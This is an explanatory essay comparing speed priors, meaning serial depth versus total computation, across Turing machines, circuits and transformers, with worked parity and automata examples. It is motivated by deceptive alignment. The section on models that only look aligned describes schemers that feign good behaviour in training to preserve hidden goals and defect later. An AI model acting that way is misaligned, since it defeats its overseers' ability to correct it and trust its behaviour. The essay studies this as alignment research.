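# Serial depth or total computation: which cost does a speed prior penalize?

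## What a speed prior is, and why deception is thought to be slow

A speed prior is a preference, in a learning process, for solutions that compute quickly. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the term around 2000 in the mathematical theory of prediction, where he weighed possible explanations of data by how long they take to run. AI safety researchers later applied the idea to models that behave well in training only to gain something afterwards. Such deception seems to take more reasoning than simply behaving well, so some researchers hope that a bias toward speed would steer training away from it. The result depends on whether speed means fewer total operations or fewer sequential steps, which are steps that must wait for an earlier result. A computation with many operations can have few sequential steps if most of the operations run in parallel. So a bias toward fewer operations may not reduce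 the number of sequential steps, and a bias toward fewer sequential steps may increase the total number of operations.

### Many solutions fit the same data

Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* continues it with 250 instead, using the formula n^5 − 5n^4 − 15n^3 + 125n^2 − 224n + 120, which gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for n = 1 to 4 and 250 for n = 5. Infinitely many formulas fit the first four numbers, so the data alone cannot determine the next one. People choose 10 because they prefer simpler rules. Machine learning researchers call this kind of preference an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning process favor one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. In probability, it is a prior, the weight a hypothesis has before any data come in.

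Neural networks have an inductive bias too, though nobody designed most of it. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gives an example that he credits to Ajeya Cotra. A network is trained to tell blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. Color and form each predict the label without error, so the network could use either. When the colors are swapped after training, the network sorts the shapes by color. According to Hubinger, gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its internal numbers in small steps to reduce error, arrives at the color rule every time.

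Hubinger admits that researchers understand these biases poorly. Training may end at nearly the same solution whatever route it takes, in which case the bias amounts to a ranking of finished solutions. He supports this with grokking, in which a network learning arithmetic performs poorly for a very long time and then settles on the exact algorithm. But the route may matter. Researchers who fine-tuned the language model BERT many times on the same data found that some of the resulting models handled new tests alike and others differed widely. Describing the bias as a speed prior, or as any prior, assumes that training does something close to ranking finished solutions, a view Hubinger leans toward only slightly.

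### From program length to running time

The best-known formal prior rewards simplicity and ignores speed. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff imagined a universal computer, one that can run any program, running programs generated by coin flips. As Hutter (2007) explains in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, the prior probability of a piece of data is the chance that such a random program prints it. A program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l), so every extra bit halves a program's weight, and the shortest programs dominate. The weight depends only on description length, the number of bits needed to write the program down, and not on how long the program runs. Because running time is unlimited, nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior, since no general procedure can decide whether a short program that is still running will ever print the data.

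Leonid Levin's measure Kt penalizes a program for both its length and its running time. If two algorithms might solve a problem and nobody knows which is faster, running both side by side until one finishes takes at most about twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin extended this idea to all programs at once by giving a program of l bits a share 2^(−l) of the running time. A program that needs t steps on its own then finishes after about 2^l × t steps of the whole search. The base-2 logarithm of that number is l + log t, and Kt is the smallest value of this sum over all programs that solve the problem. One more bit of program length therefore adds as much to the sum as doubling the running time.

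In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026, first published in 1984), Levin states that trying candidates in order of increasing Kt is as fast as the best possible algorithm, up to a constant factor, for any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Hutter warns that the constant is so large that the method in this form has no practical use.

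Schmidhuber dropped the search and kept the time-sharing. His procedure FAST computes everything computable, in phases. In phase i it runs every program of at most i bits, and a program of l bits gets 2^(i − l) steps. Each phase costs roughly twice as much as the one before. He then postulated that the total probability of all data that the procedure cannot reach within time t should be inversely proportional to t, and accordingly gave each phase half the weight of its predecessor. The result is the speed prior:

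S(x) = Σ_i 2^(−i) · S_i(x)

Here S_i(x) is the sum of 2^(−l) over all programs that print x in phase i. Data with a Levin measure of 20 can have a probability of at most 2^(−20), about one in a million. You can sample from the same distribution by tossing a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, you run a program for up to 2^i steps, using further tosses as its bits and halving the allowance each time it reads another bit.

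Schmidhuber developed the speed prior outside AI safety, by treating the history of the universe as the output of some program and asking which program to expect. He predicted that the universe will last 2^n times longer than it already has with a probability of at most 2^(−n), and that the apparent randomness of radioactive decay comes from a short, fast generator that physicists have yet to find. Two years later, in *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) presented the measure to learning theorists as a basis for predictions that, unlike Solomonoff's, a computer can calculate. He gave a more everyday motivation in *Speed Prior*, a Serious Science lecture for a general audience, where he observed that most of the data on anyone's computer took microseconds to generate, some of it hours, and very little of it days.

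*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's speed prior gives a program of l bits that runs for t steps the weight 2^(−2l)/t. The paper proposes a variant with the weight 2^(−l)/t, which follows Levin's measure more directly. Both priors penalize length as well as running time. In Schmidhuber's, an extra bit divides a program's weight by four, while doubling its running time only halves it. Both are computable, but the paper's method takes exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant, and the paper proves that no polynomial-time method exists for either.

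The difference from a pure simplicity prior is easiest to see in very small programs. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. With five internal states and two symbols, the table has ten entries and there are 16,679,880,978,201 possible machines, so 44 bits are enough to specify one. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved using proof-checking software that the slowest of these machines to stop, starting from a blank tape, does so after 47,176,870 steps. A simplicity prior gives that machine the same weight as a 44-bit program that stops at once. Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time, a little over 25 bits, which is a noticeable but hardly prohibitive penalty for 47 million steps.

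Specifying a six-state machine takes about 56 bits, a dozen more than a five-state machine. The current six-state record holder runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, a number too large to write out with ordinary exponents. A simplicity prior penalizes this machine only for the extra dozen bits, while a speed prior gives it practically no weight.

All of these definitions count steps on a machine that performs one operation at a time. On such a machine, the number of operations equals the running time, so neither Levin nor Schmidhuber had reason to distinguish them. Neural networks perform many operations at once, so the two quantities differ.

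### Models that only look aligned

AI safety researchers are interested in speed because of a kind of model that good behavior in training cannot rule out. Hubinger calls a model deceptively aligned when it looks aligned on the training data because it is trying to look aligned, as a means to some other goal. It performs well so that it can stay in training and finish with its own goal unchanged. Such a model is also called a schemer, after Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a large company and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates are saints, who really want to help, and some are sycophants, who want to please the child and will make the business look healthy to do so. Schemers want the company for their own purposes and will act like good managers until they have it.

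Hubinger distinguishes this from ordinary dishonesty. A language model that reproduces a common programming bug, though it could in some sense write the correct code, gives a false answer without any plan to deceive. The distinction matters here because planning takes computation, and a model that repeats a common bug doesn't need to plan.

A schemer behaves like a saint during training because its strategy is to look like one, so nobody can tell the two apart from their training behavior. As with the color rule and the shape rule, both models fit the training data, and inductive bias determines which one training produces.

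A speed prior might select against schemers because they have more to work out than saints do. Both must work out how to do the task, but a schemer must also keep track of its own goal, recognize that its overseers are judging it, and check whether the time has come to stop cooperating. If this extra reasoning takes computation, then among models that do the task equally well, the fastest should not be a schemer, and a learning process with a strong enough bias toward speed should not produce one. The plausibility of this informal conjecture depends on how much the extra reasoning adds, and on whether it adds to the total work, to the chain of steps that must happen in order, or to both.

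### How a transformer spends its time

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each at its own position. The network consists of layers that run in order, each starting from the results of the one before. A layer handles all positions at once. Each position gathers information from the positions before it and then processes that information. Positions cannot use each other's results from the same layer, so a step that depends on a layer's results has to happen in a later layer. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass.

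Designers choose a transformer's number of layers before training, and in the standard design every forward pass goes through all of them, whether the question is trivial or very hard. A longer text adds positions, and therefore work, but no layers. A Turing machine, by contrast, stops when it is done, so a program that finishes early saves computation. A transformer that has the answer halfway through its layers still runs the rest, so it is not obvious that a quick solution is rewarded at all.

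A model can take more successive steps than it has layers by writing out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each token it produces joins the text, and the model runs again on the longer text, so each pass can build on what earlier passes wrote. The number of layers still limits the number of successive steps within a single pass.

Transformers can learn to solve, in one forward pass, problems whose obvious solution takes far more steps than they have layers. They do this with parallel shortcuts, which replace a long sequence of steps with a few rounds of simultaneous operations. A shortcut often performs more operations in total than the step-by-step method, but fewer in succession. This matters to anyone who hopes that a speed prior already operates in training, or that engineers could add one, because the shortcuts have several possible explanations. If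 training prefers less total computation, shortcuts that do more work are evidence against that preference. If it prefers shallower computation, they are what one would expect. Training may also prefer neither, and the network may have found the shortcut because the step-by-step solution never fit into its layers.

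## Four ways to count the cost of a computation

Levin and Schmidhuber could speak of running time without further explanation because their machines perform one operation at a time. In AI safety, "speed prior" covers several different measures. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger uses the term for a whole class of priors. Some combine circuit size with circuit depth, where a circuit is a computation drawn as a network of simple operations without loops. Others combine the length of a Turing machine's program with its running time, either in the worst case or averaged over all inputs. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* lists the same four quantities as separate priors that a neural network might have. These measures often rank the same two solutions differently.

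### The four costs of one small function

The parity of a string of bits, such as an eight-bit string, is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise.

Turing machine time is the number of steps a machine takes before it stops. A machine that computes parity reads the string from left to right and needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", switching between them at every 1. After the eighth bit it reaches a blank square, writes the answer and stops, so it takes nine steps.

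Description length is the length of the program in bits, which here depends on the machine's table of rules. The table has six entries, one for each combination of two states and three symbols (0, 1 and blank). Each entry specifies one of three symbols to write, one of two directions to move, and one of three things to do next (enter either state, or stop), so it has 18 possible settings. Specifying all six entries takes about 25 bits, and the same table works for strings of any length.

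The other two costs are the size and depth of a circuit. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a circuit as a set of gates joined by wires, where each gate applies one simple operation, such as addition or multiplication, to at most two numbers. Circuit size is the number of gates. Circuit depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output, along which each operation has to wait for the one before it.

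A parity circuit can use gates that take two bits and output 1 if the bits differ. Combining eight bits takes seven such gates. If the gates form a chain, with each one adding the next bit to the result so far, the depth is seven. If they are arranged like a knockout tournament, with four gates in the first round, two in the second and one in the last, the depth is three. The two circuits therefore rank equally by size, but the tournament ranks much better by depth.

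A circuit also has a description length. Each gate needs four bits for its type, since there are 16 possible functions of two bits, and four bits for each of its two inputs, which come from the eight input bits or from other gates. That makes 12 bits per gate and 84 for the circuit's seven gates. This circuit handles only eight-bit strings. A parity circuit for 16 bits has 15 gates and needs 210 bits by the same method, while the Turing machine still needs 25.

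### Total work, depth and the number of processors

How long a circuit takes to run depends on the hardware. Let W be the total work, meaning the number of operations, and let D be the depth. A single processor needs W steps. With one processor for every gate, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, the time is proportional to the depth. For any number of processors p in between, a standard bound known as Brent's theorem applies:

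running time ≤ W/p + D

The bound follows from sorting the gates into D levels by the longest path leading to each gate. Gates on the same level don't need each other's results, so p processors can divide them up. A level with w gates then takes w/p steps, rounded up, which is less than w/p + 1. Adding up all D levels gives the bound, W/p + D. No schedule can take less time than W/p, because all the work has to be done, or less than D, because the longest chain has to run in order. The bound is therefore at most twice the best possible time.

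Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that a tiny neural network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output has a depth of nine. Counting its gates gives a total work of 47. One processor therefore needs 47 steps, and sixteen processors need nine. Four processors need 13, well within the bound of about 21. Doubling the neurons in both hidden layers raises the work to 159 but the depth only to 11, because adding eight numbers in pairs takes one more round than adding four. Increasing a network's width, the number of operations it can perform at the same time, therefore adds much more to its work than to its depth.

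The ratio W/D determines whether total work or depth limits the running time. When p is much larger than W/D, extra processors stand idle and the time is close to D. When p is much smaller, the processors are always busy and the time is close to W/p. The ratio is about five for the tiny network and far larger for a language model, whose forward pass takes billions of operations but has a depth in the thousands. Total work therefore limits the model's speed on a laptop with a few processors, while depth would limit it on a large enough cluster of chips.

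A circuit with less serial depth can require more total computation. Suppose a circuit has to output the parity after every bit, eight answers in all. The chain of seven gates already does this, since each gate's output is the parity so far. The tournament doesn't, because it never computes the parity of, say, the first five bits. A parallel circuit can compute all eight answers in three rounds, but it uses four gates in each round, 12 in total. Which circuit is faster depends on the number of processors. The chain always takes 7 steps, while the parallel circuit takes 12 steps on one processor, 6 on two and 3 on four.

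Energy also costs money. Every operation uses some, however many run at once, so the electricity bill grows with W. A company that serves many users from the same chips can give any processor that one query doesn't need to another query, so its costs grow with W even if each user's waiting time grows with D.

Some arguments about speed priors switch between serial depth and total computation without making the switch explicit. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger suggests that the human brain has a strong bias toward speed because it has a huge amount of memory but does sequential computation very slowly, which is an argument about depth. He then offers energy efficiency as a possible reason for the bias, but energy use depends at least as much on total computation.

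A dispute about an effect called double descent has the same cause. As a neural network grows, its performance on new data often improves, then gets worse until the network is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, and then improves again. Hubinger presents this as evidence against speed priors, because the smallest network that fits the data does worst. A commenter objected that these experiments vary the width, so the speed hardly changes. Hubinger was counting total work, while the commenter was counting depth. Hubinger makes this distinction in the essay and grants that the evidence doesn't count against a penalty on depth, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well.

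### Lookup tables

The costs conflict most clearly for a lookup table, which stores the answer for every input and computes nothing else. An input of n bits has 2^n possible values, so the table has 2^n entries. A circuit can find the right entry by using the first input bit to rule out half of the stored answers, the second to rule out half of the rest, and so on until one answer is left after n rounds. Each elimination uses a selector, which picks one of two stored bits with three gates and a depth of two. The first round needs 2^(n−1) selectors, and each later round needs half as many as the one before, for a total of 2^n − 1. Ignoring constant factors, the table has depth n and size 2^n.

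For the parity of eight bits, this is the worst solution on every count:

| Way of computing the parity of eight bits | Operations | Depth | Bits to write it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state Turing machine | 9 | 9 | about 25 |
| Chain of gates | 7 | 7 | 84 |
| Tournament of gates | 7 | 3 | 84 |
| Lookup table as a circuit | 765 | 16 | 256 for the answers alone |

A table has a depth advantage only when the function needs a long chain of steps. Suppose a function with a 30-bit input takes a million steps, each of which depends on the one before. A table for it has a depth of about 60 and a size of about three billion gates. The table has less than 1/10,000 of the depth of the step-by-step method, but thousands of times its size.

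Hubinger writes that pushing a speed bias far enough, for instance with a strong penalty on circuit depth, just produces a lookup table that memorizes everything. A commenter objected that a lookup table has a depth of log n, so a function that only reads off the last bit of its input needs far less depth when computed directly. Hubinger replied that he was assuming a function that needs more depth than the table, which he called a mild assumption for any realistic task. The commenter's log n agrees with the depth of n given above, because the commenter's n counts the table's entries and the earlier n counts the input's bits. For example, a table with 256 entries takes 8-bit inputs and needs eight rounds.

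A measure of depth needs a limit on size, because a lookup table can compute any function of n bits at a depth of roughly n or less, however much sequential reasoning the function seems to require. Such a table may be physically impossible. For an input of 300 bits, less than 40 letters of text, it would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define the depth of a neural network with S parameters as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and has a size polynomial in S, meaning that its size grows no faster than some fixed power of S.

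They say that the limit makes little difference for current transformers. A transformer takes in a long list of numbers for each token of its text, so its input is usually far longer than the network is deep, and a lookup table would be deeper than the network. They include the limit because future designs might be much deeper than their inputs are long without having more parameters. A polynomial limit constrains only a family of networks that keeps growing, because any single finite size lies below some polynomial. Applying the limit to one particular model therefore requires choosing an actual number of gates.

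### How much depth a reasonable number of gates can save

If we rule out circuits as large as lookup tables, it matters how much depth a polynomial number of gates can save. Converting a sequential program into a circuit is easy if the circuit's depth can match the program's number of steps. A grid can represent the computation, with one row for each of the program's t steps and one column for each square of tape it could reach in that time. Each cell's content depends only on a few cells in the row above, so a few gates per cell are enough. The circuit has about t² gates and a depth of about t.

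Williams showed in *Parallelizing Time With Polynomial Circuits* that a circuit can do somewhat better. A circuit with size polynomial in t and depth proportional to t/log t can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine that can jump to any position on its tape. Earlier general methods needed an exponential number of processors.

His method cuts the computation into blocks of log t steps. The record of one block fits into a number of bits proportional to log t, so the number of possible records is polynomial in t. The circuit can therefore check all possible records in parallel and find the right one in constant depth. In effect, each block becomes a lookup table of manageable size, and the circuit chains t/log t of these tables together.

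For a program that runs for a million steps, log t is about 20, so the depth falls to about 50,000, up to a constant factor. Reducing the depth further quickly makes the circuit much larger. Williams gives a general trade-off in which a circuit of depth d has size about 2^(t/d), again ignoring constants and polynomial factors, so halving the depth squares the size. A circuit of depth 1,000 for the same program would need about 2^1000 gates.

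Even the modest saving depends on what counts as a gate. Williams allows OR gates with any number of inputs. With gates that take only two inputs, like those in the definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, each of his large gates becomes a tree with a depth of about log t, which cancels the saving. Williams left open whether two-input gates can achieve the same saving. He conjectured that his method could be improved to reduce the depth with two-input gates to t/log log t, a saving of about a factor of four for a million steps.

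These results apply to any program, but some problems can be solved at much lower depth. Computing the parity of n bits takes n sequential steps on a Turing machine, while a circuit of the same size can do it in depth log n. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems don't allow such a large reduction in depth, though nobody has proved it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent choosing actions with partly random results, as a problem that probably has no circuit of both low depth and polynomial size.

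### Minimal circuits and fastest programs

Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* treats the fastest program for a task as its minimal circuit, the one with the fewest gates, and uses this in a proof about whether speed rules out deception. Rohin Shah, who later helped write the definition of depth above, objected in the comments that a giant lookup table can be very fast. Hubinger answered that a minimal circuit is not the same as the fastest program, because a minimal circuit has to be small in width as well as depth, which excludes a giant table.

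Shah then described a Turing machine that takes a circuit description as input and simulates the gates one by one. The machine's running time is proportional to the number of gates, so its fastest program for any task is the minimal circuit. He expected an ordinary speed prior to give similar results, but later added a note withdrawing the claim. He wrote that one speed prior agreeing with minimal circuits doesn't show that a typical speed prior would, and that the minimal circuit and the fastest program should generally differ, because the circuit has to limit both width and depth while the program has to limit only depth.

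Shah was right to withdraw the claim, but his explanation is correct only for a machine with unlimited processors. A Turing machine does one thing at a time, so its running time includes every operation, even those that could have run in parallel. The fastest programs on such a machine still differ from minimal circuits, because a program can skip work. To check whether an eight-bit string contains a 1, a program can read from the left and stop at the first 1, which takes nine steps at worst and about two on average if the bits are random. A circuit for the same task has seven gates, and all seven operate on every input. The choice between worst-case and average time, which Hubinger lists for Turing machines, therefore has no counterpart for circuits.

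The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote in a comment on Carauleanu's *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (2021) that circuits cannot memorize a large table and then use only part of it, because they have no adaptive computation. Another commenter had claimed that a program can look up an answer in constant time. Christiano replied that a lookup with an n-bit input and an m-bit output takes at least n + m operations, since the program has to read the input and write the output. This is still far fewer than the roughly 2^n gates that a circuit needs for the same table. A prior based on program time therefore penalizes lookup tables much less than a prior based on circuit size, even though both count total operations. Program time resembles circuit depth in this respect.

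A standard transformer runs all its layers on every question, just as a circuit runs all its gates, so a prior over circuits probably describes it better than a prior over programs. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* argued that priors over programs almost always give misleading intuitions about large neural networks.

### Which costs can define a prior by themselves

A prior has to divide a total probability of 1 among all the candidates, so their weights must have a finite sum. Hubinger observes that weights based on circuit size alone can meet this condition, while weights based on Turing machine time alone cannot.

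A prior over circuits can penalize size alone because there are only finitely many circuits with a given number of gates, since each gate has a limited choice of types and inputs. You can give half of the probability to circuits with one gate, a quarter to circuits with two gates, and so on, and divide each share equally among the circuits of that size. This doesn't work for Turing machine programs. A program can contain any amount of code that it never reaches, so infinitely many programs stop within, say, ten steps. If all programs with the same running time had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity. A speed prior for programs therefore needs a penalty on length as well, and both Levin's measure and Schmidhuber's prior include one.

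Hubinger's explanation for the difference is that circuit size contains its own simplicity prior, since the number of gates is a kind of description length. The method that gave 84 bits for the parity circuit gives roughly 2N × log₂ N bits for a large circuit with N gates, so the probability of an individual circuit has to fall somewhat faster than by a fixed factor for every extra gate. Halving the weight for each extra gate would not keep the sum of the weights finite, because the number of possible circuits more than doubles with each one.

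This gives circuit size a practical advantage. Anyone who uses program time has to decide how many extra bits of program a doubling in speed is worth, and Hubinger complains that nobody knows the right rate for safety purposes. Ranking the candidates by circuit size doesn't require that choice, although how steeply the probability should fall from one size to the next remains an open question. He also sees no particular reason why the balance between speed and simplicity implied by circuit size should be the one that prevents deception, and no strong reason why it shouldn't be.

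Depth alone can also define a prior if each gate has at most two inputs. In a circuit with one output and depth D, at most 2^D − 1 gates can affect the result, so there are finitely many different circuits of each depth. But this prior gives the same weight to a chain of ten gates and a full tree of 1,023 gates, because both have a depth of ten. It penalizes size only because a large circuit needs at least a few levels of depth.

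### Counting the wires

Counting gates leaves out the time signals take to travel between them in a real machine. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* proposed a family of priors that account for this. Each prior assumes a physical model of computation and gives the most weight to whichever solution produces the answer soonest under that model. In his example, circuits occupy three-dimensional space, each gate takes a fixed amount of time and room, and each wire takes time and room in proportion to its length. Gates and wires may not overlap.

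Lookup tables become slow under this rule, even though it measures only time. A table with N entries fills a volume proportional to N, so its farthest entries are about N^(1/3) away. If gates also produce heat that has to escape through the surface, the number of gates within a given distance can grow only with the square of that distance, and the farthest entries are about N^(1/2) away. For a 30-bit input, a table has a circuit depth of about 60 levels, but its longest wires would be about 1,000 gate widths long in the model without heat and about 33,000 in the model with heat. The time doubles with every three extra bits of input in the first model and every two in the second, so the table loses the advantage it had when only depth counted.

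Hubinger asked how this differs from a prior based on circuit size. The commenter gave several differences, some more convincing than others. One was that a circuit-size prior would favor one complex circuit of N−1 gates over two simple circuits of N/2 gates each, while his own prior would tend to favor the two simple circuits because they are easier to wire. He is right about the circuit-size prior, though the difference is only one gate. His claim about wiring is plausible, since each of the two circuits can fit in a smaller space.

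He also said that a circuit-size prior would favor a circuit of depth 10D with N gates over a circuit of depth D with N−1 gates. This is wrong as written, because the shallower circuit also has fewer gates, so size and depth both favor it. He probably swapped the two gate counts by mistake, since his next sentence describes the shallow circuit as slightly larger. If the deep circuit has N−1 gates and the shallow one has N, he is right that a size prior favors the deep circuit, though only by one gate, while a depth prior favors the shallow one by a factor of ten.

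He expected his own prior to typically favor the shallow circuit too, but this depends on the wiring. A million gates fill a cube about 100 gates wide. A circuit with ten levels would take about 1,000 units of time to send signals across the whole cube at each level. A circuit with 100 levels that connects only neighboring gates could finish in about 200 units, half for the gates and half for the wires, so the wire-length prior would favor the deeper circuit.

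## How a transformer can replace many steps with a few parallel ones

A tournament of gates computes parity in far fewer rounds than a chain does. Many other tasks in which each step depends on the result of the one before allow a similar shortcut. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that for any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, a transformer can compress T steps into about log T layers. For many such tasks, a fixed number of layers is enough however long the sequence is. They also trained transformers and found that the networks learn shortcuts of this kind.

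### Machines with a fixed number of states

A semiautomaton consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ, and a transition function δ, which gives the next state for every combination of current state and input. It starts in a state q₀, reads inputs σ₁, σ₂ and so on up to σ_T, and changes state by the rule

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

An automaton is a semiautomaton with an extra rule that turns states into outputs. The two-state parity machine is one example. Liu and colleagues also consider a memory unit that holds the last value written to it, a token that moves left or right along a row of cells and stays put if it would move past either end, and a Rubik's Cube, whose six inputs are turns of its faces. Any program with a fixed amount of memory is a semiautomaton, but the number of states, |Q|, doubles with each extra bit.

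The task is to output the state after every input. A recurrent neural network does this by reading one input at a time and updating an internal record. A transformer could imitate it by using one layer per input, but transformers typically have a few dozen layers and read thousands of tokens. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of inputs, T.

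Some shortcuts under this definition are too large to be useful. One is a lookup table for all possible inputs. Another splits the work into blocks, so that 32 layers handle 32 steps each and together cover 1,024 steps. With two input symbols, a layer would need a width of around 2^32, or four billion, to tell all possible blocks apart. Williams kept such tables small by limiting each block to about log t steps, which saves little depth. Liu and colleagues looked for much shallower shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with T, |Q| and the number of symbols.

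### Working out what a stretch of inputs does

A machine can start processing input 513 before it knows the state after input 512 by working out what input 513 and the inputs after it would do to every possible state.

A token sits on a row of five cells numbered 0 to 4. The input "right" moves it from cells 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to cells 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, and "left" moves it to cells 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. Each input is therefore a function on states and can be written as a list of five numbers. "Right" followed by "left" is also such a function, with the list 0, 1, 2, 3, 3. The last entry is 3 because a token in cell 4 cannot move right and then moves left. This list can replace the two moves that produced it.

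Combining functions in this way is associative, so the grouping doesn't matter. With four moves, you can combine the first two and the last two at the same time, then combine the two results. The order does matter, because "left" followed by "right" gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, which is a different list.

### The cost for 1,024 inputs

Suppose the row of five cells receives 1,024 moves. Applying them one at a time takes 1,024 lookups in the transition table, and each lookup needs the result of the one before, so the depth is 1,024.

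Combining the moves in a tree takes 1,023 compositions. Each composition takes five lookups, one for each starting cell, which can run at the same time. The first round produces 512 combined functions, the second 256, and after ten rounds one function covers the whole sequence. The total is 5,115 lookups, plus one to apply the final function to the actual starting cell. The tree does about five times as much work as the chain because it computes the result for all five possible starting cells, although the token starts in only one.

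Computing the state after every move still takes the chain 1,024 lookups, but a parallel method has to do more, as with parity. In the doubling method, every position first combines its function with the one just before it, then combines the result with the one two positions back, then four back, then eight, and so on. After ten rounds, every position holds the combined effect of all the moves up to that point. One position has nothing to combine with in the first round, two in the second, four in the third, and so on, which leaves 10,240 − 1,023 = 9,217 compositions, or 46,085 lookups. A final lookup at each position then gives the states.

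Parity takes less computation because only two functions occur, "keep" and "flip". One bit describes each function, and a single gate combines two of them. A tree and a chain therefore both take 1,023 operations, but the tree cuts the depth from 1,023 to 10. Computing the parity at every position still takes 1,023 operations with a chain, but 9,217 with doubling.

| Task with 1,024 inputs | Method | Operations | Rounds |
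|---|---|---|---|
| Five states, final state only | Step by step | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Five states, final state only | Tree | 5,115 + 1 | 10 + 1 |
| Five states, state at every position | Step by step | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Five states, state at every position | Doubling | 46,085 + 1,024 | 10 + 1 |
| Parity of the whole string | Chain | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Parity of the whole string | Tree | 1,023 | 10 |
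| Parity at every position | Chain | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Parity at every position | Doubling | 9,217 | 10 |

A shortcut cuts depth by definition, but its effect on total computation depends on the task, how many outputs you want, and how much depth you are willing to keep. Another parallel method pairs up neighboring inputs, solves the problem for the 512 pairs in the same way, and then fills in the positions it skipped. It takes 2,036 compositions instead of 9,217, but 19 rounds instead of ten.

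You can also use more memory to do fewer operations. There are 5^5 = 3,125 functions from five states to five states, so a table with an entry for every pair of them would have about 9.8 million entries. Each composition would then be a single lookup, and the tree would take about as many lookups as the chain. But a circuit that contains the table would be enormous.

### Doubling inside a transformer

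The first theorem of Liu and colleagues shows that a transformer can carry out the doubling method. For T inputs it uses log₂ T layers, rounded up, so 1,024 inputs take ten layers. With |Q| states, each position passes 2|Q| + 2 numbers from layer to layer, which is 12 for five states. Two of these numbers mark the position, and the rest hold functions.

Each layer has two attention heads, which move information between positions. One head fetches the position's own function, and the other fetches the function from a certain distance back. This distance is fixed within a layer and doubles from one layer to the next. The position markers are points on a circle, so looking back a fixed distance is a rotation. A small network called an MLP then combines the two functions at each position separately. The theorem gives the MLP's width as |Q|² + |Q| neurons, or 30 for five states, but the first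 hidden layer in the proof has 4|Q|² + |Q|, or 105.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so the number of parameters per layer depends on the number of states and not on the length of the input. With five states, a layer has about 4,800 parameters and ten layers have 48,000. Doubling the input length adds only one layer. Longer inputs also need larger weights, because a head spreads its attention over all available positions, and the weights have to grow roughly in proportion to the input length T to concentrate it on one. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) adapts this construction to weights that are only −1, 0 or 1. The depth still grows logarithmically with input length, but the width now does too.

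The operation counts in the table don't account for the fact that a transformer runs every layer at every position. A step-by-step network would need 1,024 layers, each updating 1,024 positions, so it would make about a million updates to do 1,024 useful lookups. The doubling network makes about 10,000 updates. The step-by-step network's layers could be narrower, but hardly by enough to make up a factor of 100. So the doubling network takes less total computation in a transformer, even though the step-by-step algorithm needs fewer operations.

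Liu and colleagues also note that log T layers are the minimum if each head can pick out only a constant number of positions, because the last state can depend on the first input, and information from that input needs that many layers to reach the last position.

### Counting the ones

A third way to compute parity uses a head that spreads its attention evenly. The head adds up all the 1s so far, and the MLP then computes the parity from that count. This takes a single layer.

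The parallel solution needs a wide MLP. Attention weights sum to 1, so a head computes an average. Liu and colleagues add a dummy position that absorbs the leftover weight, which makes the result proportional to the count. The MLP then stores the answer for every possible count, using four neurons for each. For a counter that returns to zero after n steps, their upper bound on the width is 4nT, where T is the number of inputs. For parity (n = 2) with 1,024 inputs, that is 8,192 neurons, though about half as many would be enough because there are only 1,025 possible counts. With a periodic activation function such as sine, the width would not depend on T, because parity repeats every two counts.

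The network runs those 8,192 neurons at each of 1,024 positions, for a total of 8.4 million evaluations. Attention also recounts from the start at each position, which means adding up about 525,000 terms, where a running count would take 1,023 additions. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shallow transformers trained on counting tasks also recompute the answer at each position instead of carrying a running state forward. With only two layers, they could not carry one for more than a couple of steps.

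Liu and colleagues use the number of layers and the depth interchangeably, which is reasonable if adding any number of values counts as a single operation. With two-input gates, as in the definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, adding 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds, and adding the outputs of 8,192 neurons takes another 13. The one-layer network therefore has a circuit depth of at least 23, more than twice that of the plain tournament of gates.

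The ten-layer doubling network also has a circuit depth well above ten. Each head computes a weighted sum over all positions, even though nearly all the weights are close to zero, so ten layers of these sums take about 100 rounds of addition. A circuit that fetched the one relevant value directly would avoid these sums. With two-input gates, any output that depends on all T inputs has a circuit depth of at least log₂ T, even if a single layer computes it.

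### When a fixed number of layers is enough

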